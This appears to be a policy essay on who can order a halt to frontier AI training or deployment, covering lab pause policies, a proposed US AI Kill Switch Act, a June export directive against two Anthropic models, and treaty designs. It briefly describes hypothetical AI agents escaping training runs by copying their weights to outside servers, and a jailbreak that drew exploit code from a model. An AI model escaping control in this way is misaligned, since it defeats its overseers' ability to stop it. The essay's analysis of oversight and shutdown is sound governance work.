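Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) and *The end of voluntary pauses* (Transformer, 2026) reported the change.

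The argument for the change is that stopping alone may not make anyone safer. If a less careful rival is just behind, pausing lets it take the lead, and the world gets the same capability from a worse developer. This is a serious argument, but leading companies are often close together, so the exception to pausing would often apply. If two evenly matched companies both adopted it, neither would have to pause, however worried both were. Anthropic also has to judge for itself how far ahead it is.

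OpenAI's framework has a narrower exception. If a rival releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm this rigorously, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the rival. Since a halt at the Critical level lasts until safeguards meet the standard, lowering the standard could presumably shorten the halt.

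Neither exception prevents small stops. Anthropic halted all its hacking tests in July, five months after it changed its policy.

*All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of the companies' 2025 policies, reports that Anthropic escalates high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. The comparison also quotes a Google DeepMind clause under which "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. The clause doesn't mention halting training, and it lists three councils as examples, joined by "and/or", without specifying which has final authority.

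### The developer's conflict of interest

The developer has the best evidence about its own runs and pays most of the cost of stopping them, so even an honest company might stop too late. If a halt costs the same whether or not it proves necessary, the earlier formula simplifies, and halting makes sense when the probability of a breach exceeds the cost of the halt divided by the harm it would avert. The figures below are invented.

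| Whose calculation | Cost of the halt | Harm averted | Halt if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public's | $200 million | $20 billion | 1% |
| The company's, counting only harm that it would pay for itself | $200 million | $2 billion | 10% |
| The company's, also counting $1 billion of business lost to a rival | $1.2 billion | $2 billion | 60% |

An alert that implies a 7% chance of a breach would justify a halt from the public's point of view but not from the company's, even if everyone is honest and takes the evidence into account. The $1 billion is mostly a private loss, because customers still get their product from another company.

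The conflict is weakest for small stops. Pausing a single test costs a company very little, so commercial pressure is a poor explanation for the decision in June, and a misjudgment seems more likely. The conflict grows with the size of the run, and decisions about larger runs are also made higher up, by the people with the most at stake.

Companies do sometimes accept large costs. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, described the August pause as OpenAI's first in response to safety concerns and reported outside experts' estimate that investigating the attack used $4 million to $15 million worth of computing. OpenAI's safety lead, Mia Glaese, told reporters that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident* quotes an assurance that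 OpenAI will meet higher safety standards even when this slows its development.

That is decent evidence that a company can act against its short-term interest. But the pause came after the attack was public, when carrying on would also have damaged OpenAI's reputation, so it's weaker evidence of what a company would do with a warning that only its own staff had seen. Pachocki called for tools to coordinate the pace of development across companies and countries, which fits the last row of the table. If rivals stopped too, the $1 billion would drop out of the calculation and the company's threshold would fall from 60% to 10%. Coordination wouldn't close the remaining gap between 10% and 1%, which exists because most of the harm would fall on other people.

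The developer also controls who else sees the evidence. The Next Web reports that OpenAI declined to give Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui the logs from July, and that Casar called the refusal deeply concerning. A company can have good reasons to withhold logs, which may contain credentials or details of unfixed flaws, but it could still let a trusted outsider read them on its premises.

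### Can outsiders order a stop?

One proposal is to station outside evaluators inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and committed his company to it. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Evaluators already on site could see a warning while there is still time to respond, unlike investigators who arrive after an attack. Until now, both of OpenAI's frameworks have largely let the company decide when to consult outsiders.

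The pledges concern access, so embedded evaluators could presumably report what they find but not order a stop. Even so, an executive will find an alert harder to ignore knowing that an independent person has read it too. How much harder depends on whom the evaluators may tell. They are another advisory group if they report only to the chief executive, but if they can go straight to the board or a regulator, they can alert somebody with the power to stop the run.

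In the voluntary White House accord of 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). An auditor can normally only report, usually after the event. A board committee can do more if the board has delegated its authority, because executives answer to the board. But that power comes from the company's own governing documents, and OpenAI's board already had a safety committee in July. The accord might help more at companies without such a committee, though they could ignore it without breaking the law.

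Employees are closer to the evidence than any auditor. Under the Preparedness Framework, anyone at OpenAI can report a suspected violation, and the company promises to investigate. Staff can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and the advisory group's recommendation. California's Senate Bill 53 protects employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not retaliate against them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it.

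Monthly updates are adequate for a complaint about company policy, but too slow for an agent that can take credentials in 26 minutes. Neither the law nor the framework requires pausing a run while someone investigates a report. One easy improvement would be to treat an alarm from a qualified employee as a highest-priority alert, so that the same 30-minute default applies. Some employees would raise alarms out of excessive caution or to settle a grudge, but each of those alarms would pause only one run briefly, and the company would have a record of who raised every alarm and whether it was false.

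## When a government can order a halt

A government can force a company to stop, which an embedded evaluator or a worried employee can't. But Congress has never passed a law for halting a dangerous AI system. When the Commerce Department wanted to keep foreigners from accessing two Anthropic models in June 2026, it used export law, and nearly every customer lost access for more than two weeks. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security a power designed for emergencies. As drafted, the act would work badly against a model still in training, though fairly well against a product that misbehaves after release.

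### An order under the AI Kill Switch Act

The procedure starts when the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that a covered incident has occurred. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the Secretary acts through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, and must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom has a veto. The bill sets no standard of proof, so one Secretary might act on a strong suspicion while another might wait for a forensic report.

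The Secretary may then order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The bill lists four actions that an order may include:

- stopping inference
- ending users' access
- suspending particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- shutting the system down

The company must preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (the automatic record of what the system did), warn users as far as it can, and confirm that it has carried out the order. The department must then verify that the company has complied. The Secretary must also send Congress a report on the determination and each action ordered, but the bill sets no deadline.

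In a hypothetical case, a company takes all 15 days that the bill allows for reporting an incident, and the Secretary issues an order the next day.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company becomes aware of the incident |
| 15 | Its report is due |
| 16 | The Secretary issues the order |
| 18 | Last day to petition the Secretary for reconsideration |
| 23 | Last day for the Secretary to answer a petition filed on day 18 |
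| 76 | Last day to ask the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit to review the order |

A petition to the Secretary doesn't suspend the order, and if the Secretary hasn't answered after five days, the petition counts as refused. This default is sensible in an emergency because a company shouldn't be able to restart a dangerous system merely because the department is overwhelmed. But it also lets the official who issued the order reject the petition without giving a reason.

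The company doesn't have to wait 60 days before going to court. The rule against suspending an order applies only to the petition to the Secretary, so the judges could presumably pause the order while they considered the case. But the bill sets no deadline for a ruling and no expiry date for the order, so a company could win its case months after the halt had harmed it.

The fine for defying an order is up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. A company that just meets the bill's revenue test of $500 million a year from the technology earns about $1.4 million a day from it, so it couldn't defy the order for long. For a company with $60 billion in annual revenue, or about $164 million a day, the maximum fine would be about 12% of revenue, which it might be willing to pay in a close race with a rival. The department must also give notice and offer a hearing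 before imposing a fine. A court order would probably work faster, and the Secretary can ask the Attorney General to seek one even before a violation.

The bill's exception for technical defects could weaken the whole scheme, and it is far too generous for a law meant to guarantee that the off switch works. If a "technical defect" causes a violation and the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it, the bill doesn't count it as a violation. So if the Secretary orders a shutdown, the shutdown software fails, and the company repairs it four weeks later, the company could argue that it owes nothing.

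### Would the Act reach a model in training?

Suppose a company is training a successor to its best-selling model. An agent in the training run gets onto the internet and copies the weights to a rented server. The Secretary learns of this the next morning and wants the run stopped.

Stopping a training run isn't one of the four listed actions. The Secretary could argue that an order "may include" those actions, which suggests that others are possible, or that ending the run is a way of shutting the system down. The company could reply that every listed action concerns a model in use, and that Congress would have mentioned training if it had meant to include it. Both readings are plausible, and the first company to receive such an order would have good reason to ask a court to decide between them.

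The answer might depend on the kind of training. In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate attempts at tasks, and engineers often use much the same software for this as for serving customers. An order to stop "inference", a word the bill doesn't define, could therefore stall the run. It would have much less effect on pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from existing text and other data.

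Before reaching that argument, the Secretary would have to show that the Act covers the company. The company must offer its technology to third parties and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. As in the July case, coverage depends on whether that technology means the particular model or the company's AI in general. If it means the model, an unreleased model fails both tests, and a newly released one still fails the revenue test. Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale in June 2026, so it earned nothing from that model in 2025 and couldn't meet the revenue test before 2027. If it means the company's AI in general, the biggest developers would qualify.

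Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out the same problem for the July attack. Yet the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to that attack and to the June dispute over Anthropic's models. The bill covers the June dispute no better, because that dispute concerned a user tricking a model into doing something its safeguards should have blocked, which is a covered incident only if it leads to something worse.

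The emergency power also can't be used before an incident, so the bill provides nothing like a provisional halt. Even if a model did so well on a hacking test that everyone involved wanted a pause, the Secretary couldn't order one. The Secretary must consider requiring companies to be *able* to take graduated measures in response to a "credible risk", such as reducing the computing power allocated to a system, but can order action only after an incident.

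Even after an incident, an order can cover only "the covered entity at issue". If four other developers used the same vulnerable software, the Secretary would have to wait for an incident at each of them. The Secretary would also usually depend on the company to report what had happened. The department could subpoena documents and testimony, but it would first need some reason to ask.

The Secretary could close part of the gap by regulation. When updating the Act's coverage each year, the Secretary must consider whether to include work that could advance AI capabilities relevant to national security, a description that could easily fit an unreleased model. But a company might challenge a rule that removed a sales test Congress had written into the law, so amending the Act would be safer. Congress could add stopping a training run to the list of actions and cover any company that has spent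 $100 million on computing for a system, whether or not the system is finished or on sale.

### How Washington suspended two models in June

The federal government has already forced a frontier model off the market once. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners working on defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, Anthropic received an export control directive that cited national security authorities. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it had to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers.

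Export law can apply to people inside the United States because American rules may treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export, wherever the two people are. The Commerce Department administers most of these rules, and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, took part in the talks that followed.

The stated evidence was thin. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials described the evidence only verbally. The evidence concerned a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and CyberScoop both trace the directive to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

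Anthropic's main reply was that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, so its claim needed independent checking, which an outside tester could do quickly. If the claim was right, there was little case for the suspension, because attackers could switch to another model within hours. The halt would then avert no harm, and under the earlier formula it wouldn't be worth ordering, whatever the probability.

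A short suspension might still have been reasonable while officials ran that check, but this one lasted 18 days. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials, and that the government promised to lift the restrictions once Anthropic addressed its concerns. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

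Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a small model that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models for testing, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examined the old and new safeguards and, in Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the suspension seems to have done a great deal of damage to get a minor flaw fixed.

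Lutnick wrote that his department and Anthropic had worked together to "analyze and approve Fable 5", Paubox reports. That sounds like licensing, but the administration's stated policy rules out requiring a license before release. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the outcome but warned of "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". His warning was justified, because officials had imposed the restriction without a published test and lifted it after private talks, so other developers couldn't learn from the case what would trigger such an order or end it. DW also mentions a request that OpenAI limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

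The June directive shows how fast a government can act. Anthropic complied immediately, without a hearing or a finding that anything had gone wrong. But the directive is an imperfect precedent for an escape during training. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that it didn't order a general shutdown. Anthropic shut the models down for everyone because it couldn't tell who its users were. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says that companies now need to evaluate whether to adopt internal controls on users' nationality. A company with such controls could obey the same order and keep the model running for Americans.

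An order restricting access also does not stop training. As far as the published terms go, Anthropic's American staff could have spent those 18 days training the next model. The government cut off foreign users because it feared misuse by people. That restriction would not stop a copy that an American engineer had started from acting without anyone's instruction.

### Other bills and powers

None of the other measures would let an official stop a training run at short notice, except possibly a British amendment that failed.

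| Measure | What it would allow or require | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US House) | Homeland Security could order a company to restrict or shut down a system | In committee on 26 November |
| AI Emergency Button Act (US Senate) | Developers would install a switch and decide when to use it | Fast-track attempt failed on 16 September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (both chambers) | Training of the largest models would pause until a new department had safety rules | Introduced in September and sent to committee |
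| California executive order | Experts would recommend changes to state law, including a kill switch | Recommendations due on 16 November |
| UK amendment NC12 | A minister could gain the power to shut down data centres, or AI systems in them | Rejected by the government |
| EU AI Act | The Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | In force, with enforcement powers since August |

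Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wants any advanced AI model sold in the United States to have a kill switch. His AI Emergency Button Act would leave the company in charge of using it, so it wouldn't help if the company and the government disagreed about whether there was an emergency. Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked the bill by objecting when Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, which any one senator can refuse, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). His objection tells us little about how a full vote would go. The day before, Stanciuc (2026) had reported that Congress had no timetable for voting on any of its main AI bills, in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

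The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning a system above a threshold of 10²⁵ calculations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Some people who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The pause would apply without anyone having to detect or declare an escape. That would suit people who think the ordinary daily risk is already too high, but it would give little help to an official who wants to stop a single run immediately.

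In California, Governor Gavin Newsom's order of 18 September didn't create a kill switch either. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists four changes to state law that he asked experts to consider. Frontier companies would host an independent verification organisation on site. That organisation would set the standard for checking companies' safety documents and keep testing whether the kill switch worked. The definition of a critical safety incident would expand to include losses of control like the Hugging Face attack, which would fix much of the weakness in Senate Bill 53. None of the four changes names an official who could order a company to use its switch.

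In 2024 Newsom vetoed a similar proposal, Senate Bill 1047, which would have required certain developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. The bill counted training among the things a full shutdown had to stop, a provision the federal bill lacks. The experts' recommendations could lead to a special session of the legislature, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), but they would not bind anyone without new legislation.

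Federal law could also limit what California does. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas including incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, published a summary on 19 November under which more protective state laws would remain, but revised bill text hadn't followed.

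Alex Sobel, a British Labour MP, tried to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the country's rules for essential digital services. The text in ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment* would have allowed regulations to give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them, during "an AI security or operational emergency". According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, the target was a catastrophic risk to people's lives, essential services or national security. The proposals also provided for drills and a High Court challenge.

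This power applies to a data centre, so it would matter much less whether the model inside was on sale, finished or half-trained. Cutting off the data centre stops the model, but it also stops every other customer's work there, so a minister would need a strong reason to do it. The power also does not cover training runs abroad, such as one in Texas.

The government rejected the amendment. The bill already lets ministers direct regulated organisations when national security is at risk, and it brings large data centres under regulation, so it is fair to argue that Britain doesn't need a special clause. But the bill is about cybersecurity. If an AI system were causing harm that nobody would call a cyberattack, lawyers might have to work out during the emergency whether the general power applied.

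Pinsent Masons reported that the House of Lords would begin its committee scrutiny of the bill in September. Lord Clement-Jones proposed an amendment, listed in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments*, that would remove a minister's power to change by regulation how Parliament scrutinises a code of practice. Peers who dislike that kind of delegation would presumably also have disliked Sobel's version, which left a shutdown power to regulations.

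Article 93 of the EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $60 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.8 billion, equal to 90 days of the highest fine under the Kill Switch Act. But the procedure has no emergency timetable, and the Commission may start with a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The power also concerns models on the market, so a developer that hadn't released its model could argue that there was nothing to restrict or recall.

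The next Congress may be friendlier to these ideas. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that November's elections left Democrats with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lieu has since become chair of the House Democratic caucus. He wants to pass his bill before the current Congress ends in early January; otherwise he would have to reintroduce it. A presidential veto would be a serious obstacle in either Congress. Overriding one takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, so if every member voted, Democrats in the next Congress would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

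### Should a minister hold this power?

Supporters of the bill want the authority to be clear before anyone needs it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, quoted in the bill's launch announcement, praised its sponsors for acting "before a crisis forces the question". What happened in June supports his point, since officials who wanted a model off the market had to treat the problem as a matter of export law. Even Anthropic, while objecting to the directive, accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent, fair process set out in law.

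Public support is harder to judge. The announcement cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability, but voters might be more divided about whether a member of the president's cabinet should control it.

Paul objected that Congress was about to impose an open-ended requirement on a technology it didn't understand. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses drug prescriptions. The House bill's thresholds for computing costs and revenue mostly avoid this problem, but the bill also covers companies that operate a system that "incorporates" a frontier model. A large medical software company that earned enough from such a product could come under the Act. The trigger is also vague where it depends on whether a system was pursuing an unintended goal, so a Secretary who wanted to stretch it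 probably could.

Political misuse is the more serious worry. When the controls ended, Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick said the government had been ensuring that Fable 5 had "alignment" with US interests. Officials could apply that standard to almost any product of a company they disliked. The Kill Switch Act would be an improvement because it would require the Secretary to identify a defined incident, consult two other officials, report to Congress and defend the order in court. One weakness is that it would exempt information companies submit in confidence from freedom-of-information requests. This would protect trade secrets but make it harder for outsiders to judge whether an order was justified.

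The bill leaves the government's older power under export law in place, so an administration that found the Act's conditions inconvenient could use that law instead. If Congress is worried about political misuse, it should make the Act the only way to order a shutdown on safety grounds, or at least require the same report and court review whichever law the government uses.

A government can also misuse the power by not using it. Under the Act, the Secretary "may" order a halt but is never required to, and nobody else can order one. The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that in September President Trump dismissed fears about AI as a hoax. A Secretary who serves such a president might decline to order a halt despite very good evidence, especially if the president admires the company involved.

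One remedy would be to require the Secretary to decide within 24 hours once CISA's director or an independent evaluator certifies that an incident has probably occurred. The Secretary would have to give the decision and the reasons for it in writing. The Secretary could still refuse, but Congress would know who was responsible.

TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises another objection, that a halt could disrupt businesses that depend on these models. If a hospital's scheduling system ran on a model that was suddenly shut down, staff would have to arrange schedules by phone. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether companies should be able to move customers to a backup or an earlier version. In June, Anthropic's older models stayed available, so many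 customers presumably had an alternative.

This objection is much weaker against a halt to training. Customers don't use a half-trained model, so stopping the run for three days doesn't interrupt any hospital or bank, although the developer loses time and money. The Act lists the actions that would hurt bystanders most but omits a training halt, which would barely affect them. Congress could reasonably let the Secretary quickly pause training for a few days on limited evidence, and require much stronger evidence before anyone shuts down a service that millions of people use.

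Critics also warn that slowing American developers would make the country less competitive. A company that pauses for three days loses less than 1% of a year's work, but an open-ended halt could give a rival abroad time to catch up, and an American Secretary has no authority to stop a training run in China.

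## Which international body could hold an emergency vote

A government may need help from abroad to shut down an AI system. If an agent in an American training run copies the weights to a rented server in another country, the US government can stop the run, but it needs the server's owner or the host country to switch off the copy. A single run can also depend on several governments. On 16 November, the United States tightened its rules to keep Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres, according to CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*. If a Chinese company trained a model on such chips in a third country, China could order the company to stop, the host country could cut the power, and the United States could withhold further chips.

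A state that halts alone may also fear falling behind. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up after an American pause of about six months. They thought the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up if the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere. The gap may have changed since then, but a three-day halt would use up less than 2% of a six-month lead, so the fear is reasonable mainly when a halt is open-ended.

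An international decision matters most when a halt has to last for months, or when the flaw or an escaped copy is already in several countries. The body making that decision would need the main AI powers as members, access to evidence, some control over computing power and the legal authority to bind states, and no existing body has all four.

### What the UN Security Council could order

The UN Security Council can already make legally binding decisions. It has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten elected ones. A non-procedural resolution needs nine votes and fails if any permanent member votes against it. An abstention doesn't count as a veto.

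Member states agree under Article 25 of the UN Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions. To impose a halt, the Council would normally first determine under Article 39 that there was a threat to the peace. The Charter doesn't define such a threat, so the Council could decide that an escaped AI system was one. Article 40 lets it call for provisional measures, similar to a provisional halt, while it considers what else to do. Article 41 lets it impose measures short of force.

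A resolution could therefore require every state to stop AI training runs above a certain size for 30 days. That would be new, but the Council has imposed general duties before. Less than three weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it ordered all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism.

The Council can also act quickly. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Council took less than a day to demand that it withdraw. But that invasion was visible to everyone, and a model's escape from a data centre might be visible only to its developer. The Council has no inspectors inside AI companies, so it would depend on the developer's home state for the logs. For most frontier models, that state is the United States or China, and either could withhold the evidence and then veto the resolution. The Charter requires a state to abstain from some votes on the peaceful settlement of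 its own disputes, but not from votes on enforcement.

The veto could also make it harder to end a halt. If the resolution had no expiry date, the Council would need a second resolution to lift the halt, which any permanent member could block. A permanent member that was behind in AI might be happy to leave everyone's training stopped.

Even a binding resolution would bind states rather than companies, so the US government would still need authority under American law to stop the run. The AI Kill Switch Act might not provide it. The UN Participation Act of 1945 lets the president carry out Security Council sanctions, but Congress wrote it for dealings with foreign countries and their nationals, so it would be an awkward basis for stopping an American company's training run in Texas.

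### Where the powers stood in September

On 23 September 2026, the Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France, which held the presidency that month, called the meeting.

The United States ruled out anything like an emergency council. *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* (dpa-AFX) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said rapid progress was no reason to pause development and that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance". He also had a practical objection, quoted in the Indian Express: "You cannot govern technology you do not understand". He wanted the Council to focus on sharing best practices that would help countries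 build their own expertise.

China was more open to cooperation. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for better emergency response and cross-border cooperation on AI. But he also attacked "certain major Powers" for using monopoly to preserve their technological edge. Supporting emergency cooperation in general doesn't commit China to letting foreigners stop a Chinese training run or to opening a Chinese data centre to inspectors.

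*安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports that Russia's representative wanted each state to decide its own controls and any dialogue between governments to proceed by consensus. That makes at least two permanent members likely to oppose a standing power to halt training.

Britain and France were friendlier. Ed Miliband, the British Foreign Secretary, told the Council that governments couldn't "outsource to private companies" their duty to protect people. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists his priorities as rigorous testing, more visibility into what companies are doing, and stronger defences against incidents. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called for an international framework to regulate AI.

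The experts and company heads mostly asked for things that would have to exist before a vote could work. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Sam Altman wanted fast, accurate reporting and secure channels for warning governments and operators of critical infrastructure. Dario Amodei called for ways to verify what states were doing, as well as narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

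Bengio also rejected the companies' claim that competition prevents them from slowing down. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can", he said (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). He is right about small stops, but the companies' claim is stronger for a stop lasting months.

An emergency could change these positions, but perhaps not helpfully. If an agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory, the United States might support a halt aimed at China, and China could veto it. The reverse would happen if the laboratory were American.

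### A council of Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), propose a separate treaty body. Its Executive Council would start with only the United States and China as members and would act by unanimous consensus. Other states with significant power over AI could join later. A small council can change the rules quickly, and no agreement would be worth much without those two countries.

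A Coalition Technical Body under the council would track AI chips, inspect data centres and monitor permitted training runs. It would therefore have its own evidence, unlike the Security Council. MIRI's *Summary* describes the draft's main limits, which are measured in floating-point operations, the basic calculations in training.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
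| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Needs approval, and the technical body monitors it |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The limit for further training of an existing model is lower, at 10²³ operations. By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations, at least ten times the highest limit. So the treaty would keep frontier training halted, and emergencies would concern the smaller runs it still allowed.

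The technical body could pause one of those runs if its monitoring revealed something alarming. In an emergency, its Director-General could also change key thresholds for up to thirty days without the Executive Council's approval.

In a hypothetical case, laboratories in three countries have approval for training runs of 5 × 10²³ operations. All three use the same software, and one model escapes through a flaw in that software. The Director-General lowers the ceiling to 10²³ that afternoon. The other two runs have already passed the new ceiling, so they have to stop as well. Thirty days later, the old ceiling returns unless the United States and China both agree to keep the new one.

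This is a good design for a provisional halt, because one official can start it before two governments have agreed on the facts. It is much weaker after that, because either government could let the emergency limit lapse. That government might not even have to wait thirty days, since council members can veto the technical body's decisions. Requiring unanimity would also let either government protect its own laboratories.

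MIRI's summary of the fifteen articles does not mention an escaped system. The closest provision is the power to pause a monitored run, which could be used after an escape. Another article gives a state five days to answer an inquiry about a possible violation, which is slow if a copy is spreading. A third authorises sanctions and, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military action against a state or actor attempting to develop superintelligence, but an escaped copy of an existing model might not be attempting that.

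The draft's rules on chips would cover some escaped copies. States would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, an advanced Nvidia chip, into a monitored facility, so a copy running on a larger unmonitored cluster would be on hardware that already breaks the rules. But a copy running on 16 H100s or fewer, and not training anything, might not put anyone in breach. The draft needs a separate clause on escapes, requiring members to warn each other and help find copies.

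*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes similar training limits but a different council. The council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and none would have a veto. Here too, the Director-General could impose urgent changes for thirty days. The council could extend them by consensus or, if it reached none within 24 hours, by majority vote.

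This draft also gives the treaty's agency the clearest power to halt training of any proposal here. If monitoring showed worrying capabilities or behaviour, the agency could order a pause in "a training run or class of training runs" until it judged them safe. An escape from a monitored run would surely count as worrying behaviour, and an order covering a whole class could apply to every developer with the same flaw. It would be difficult to persuade the United States or China to join a body in which the other members could outvote it.

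### Letting a minority halt the work

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, another proposal for international control, would let a minority of member states force a shutdown instead of requiring unanimity. It would concentrate most of the computing power for frontier AI in a few secure facilities under a new international organisation. Roughly 30% of member states, acting together, could then use shared remote off-switches to disable computing infrastructure. A large enough minority could also vote to pause AI progress against the organisation's wishes.

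The share is meant to be low enough that a group of states couldn't shield a dangerous project by colluding or declining to act, but high enough that no single state or handful of states could abuse the vote. Smaller countries would have real influence, which they would lack in a council of two.

A 30% voting threshold might be too low to prevent abuse. If 60 states joined, 18 of them could switch off a data centre. The European Union's 27 members would have enough votes by themselves, and so would many other blocs. States with no AI industry would lose little by voting for a halt, and might ask for money or access to technology in return for voting against one. The paper accepts that the threshold could be higher, possibly above half, though this would make it easier to shield a dangerous project.

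A low voting threshold makes more sense for a three-day halt than for a six-month one. If 18 states could impose a short halt but needed many more votes to extend it, they could act on a warning without gaining lasting control over everyone else's research.

Under the proposal, individual states could attack the organisation's facilities as a last resort if the organisation itself were captured. It would place those facilities in remote areas to limit harm to civilians. The possibility of attack is a check on the organisation, but a dispute over whether it had been captured could turn into a war.

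### Compute caps, emergency plans and the G20

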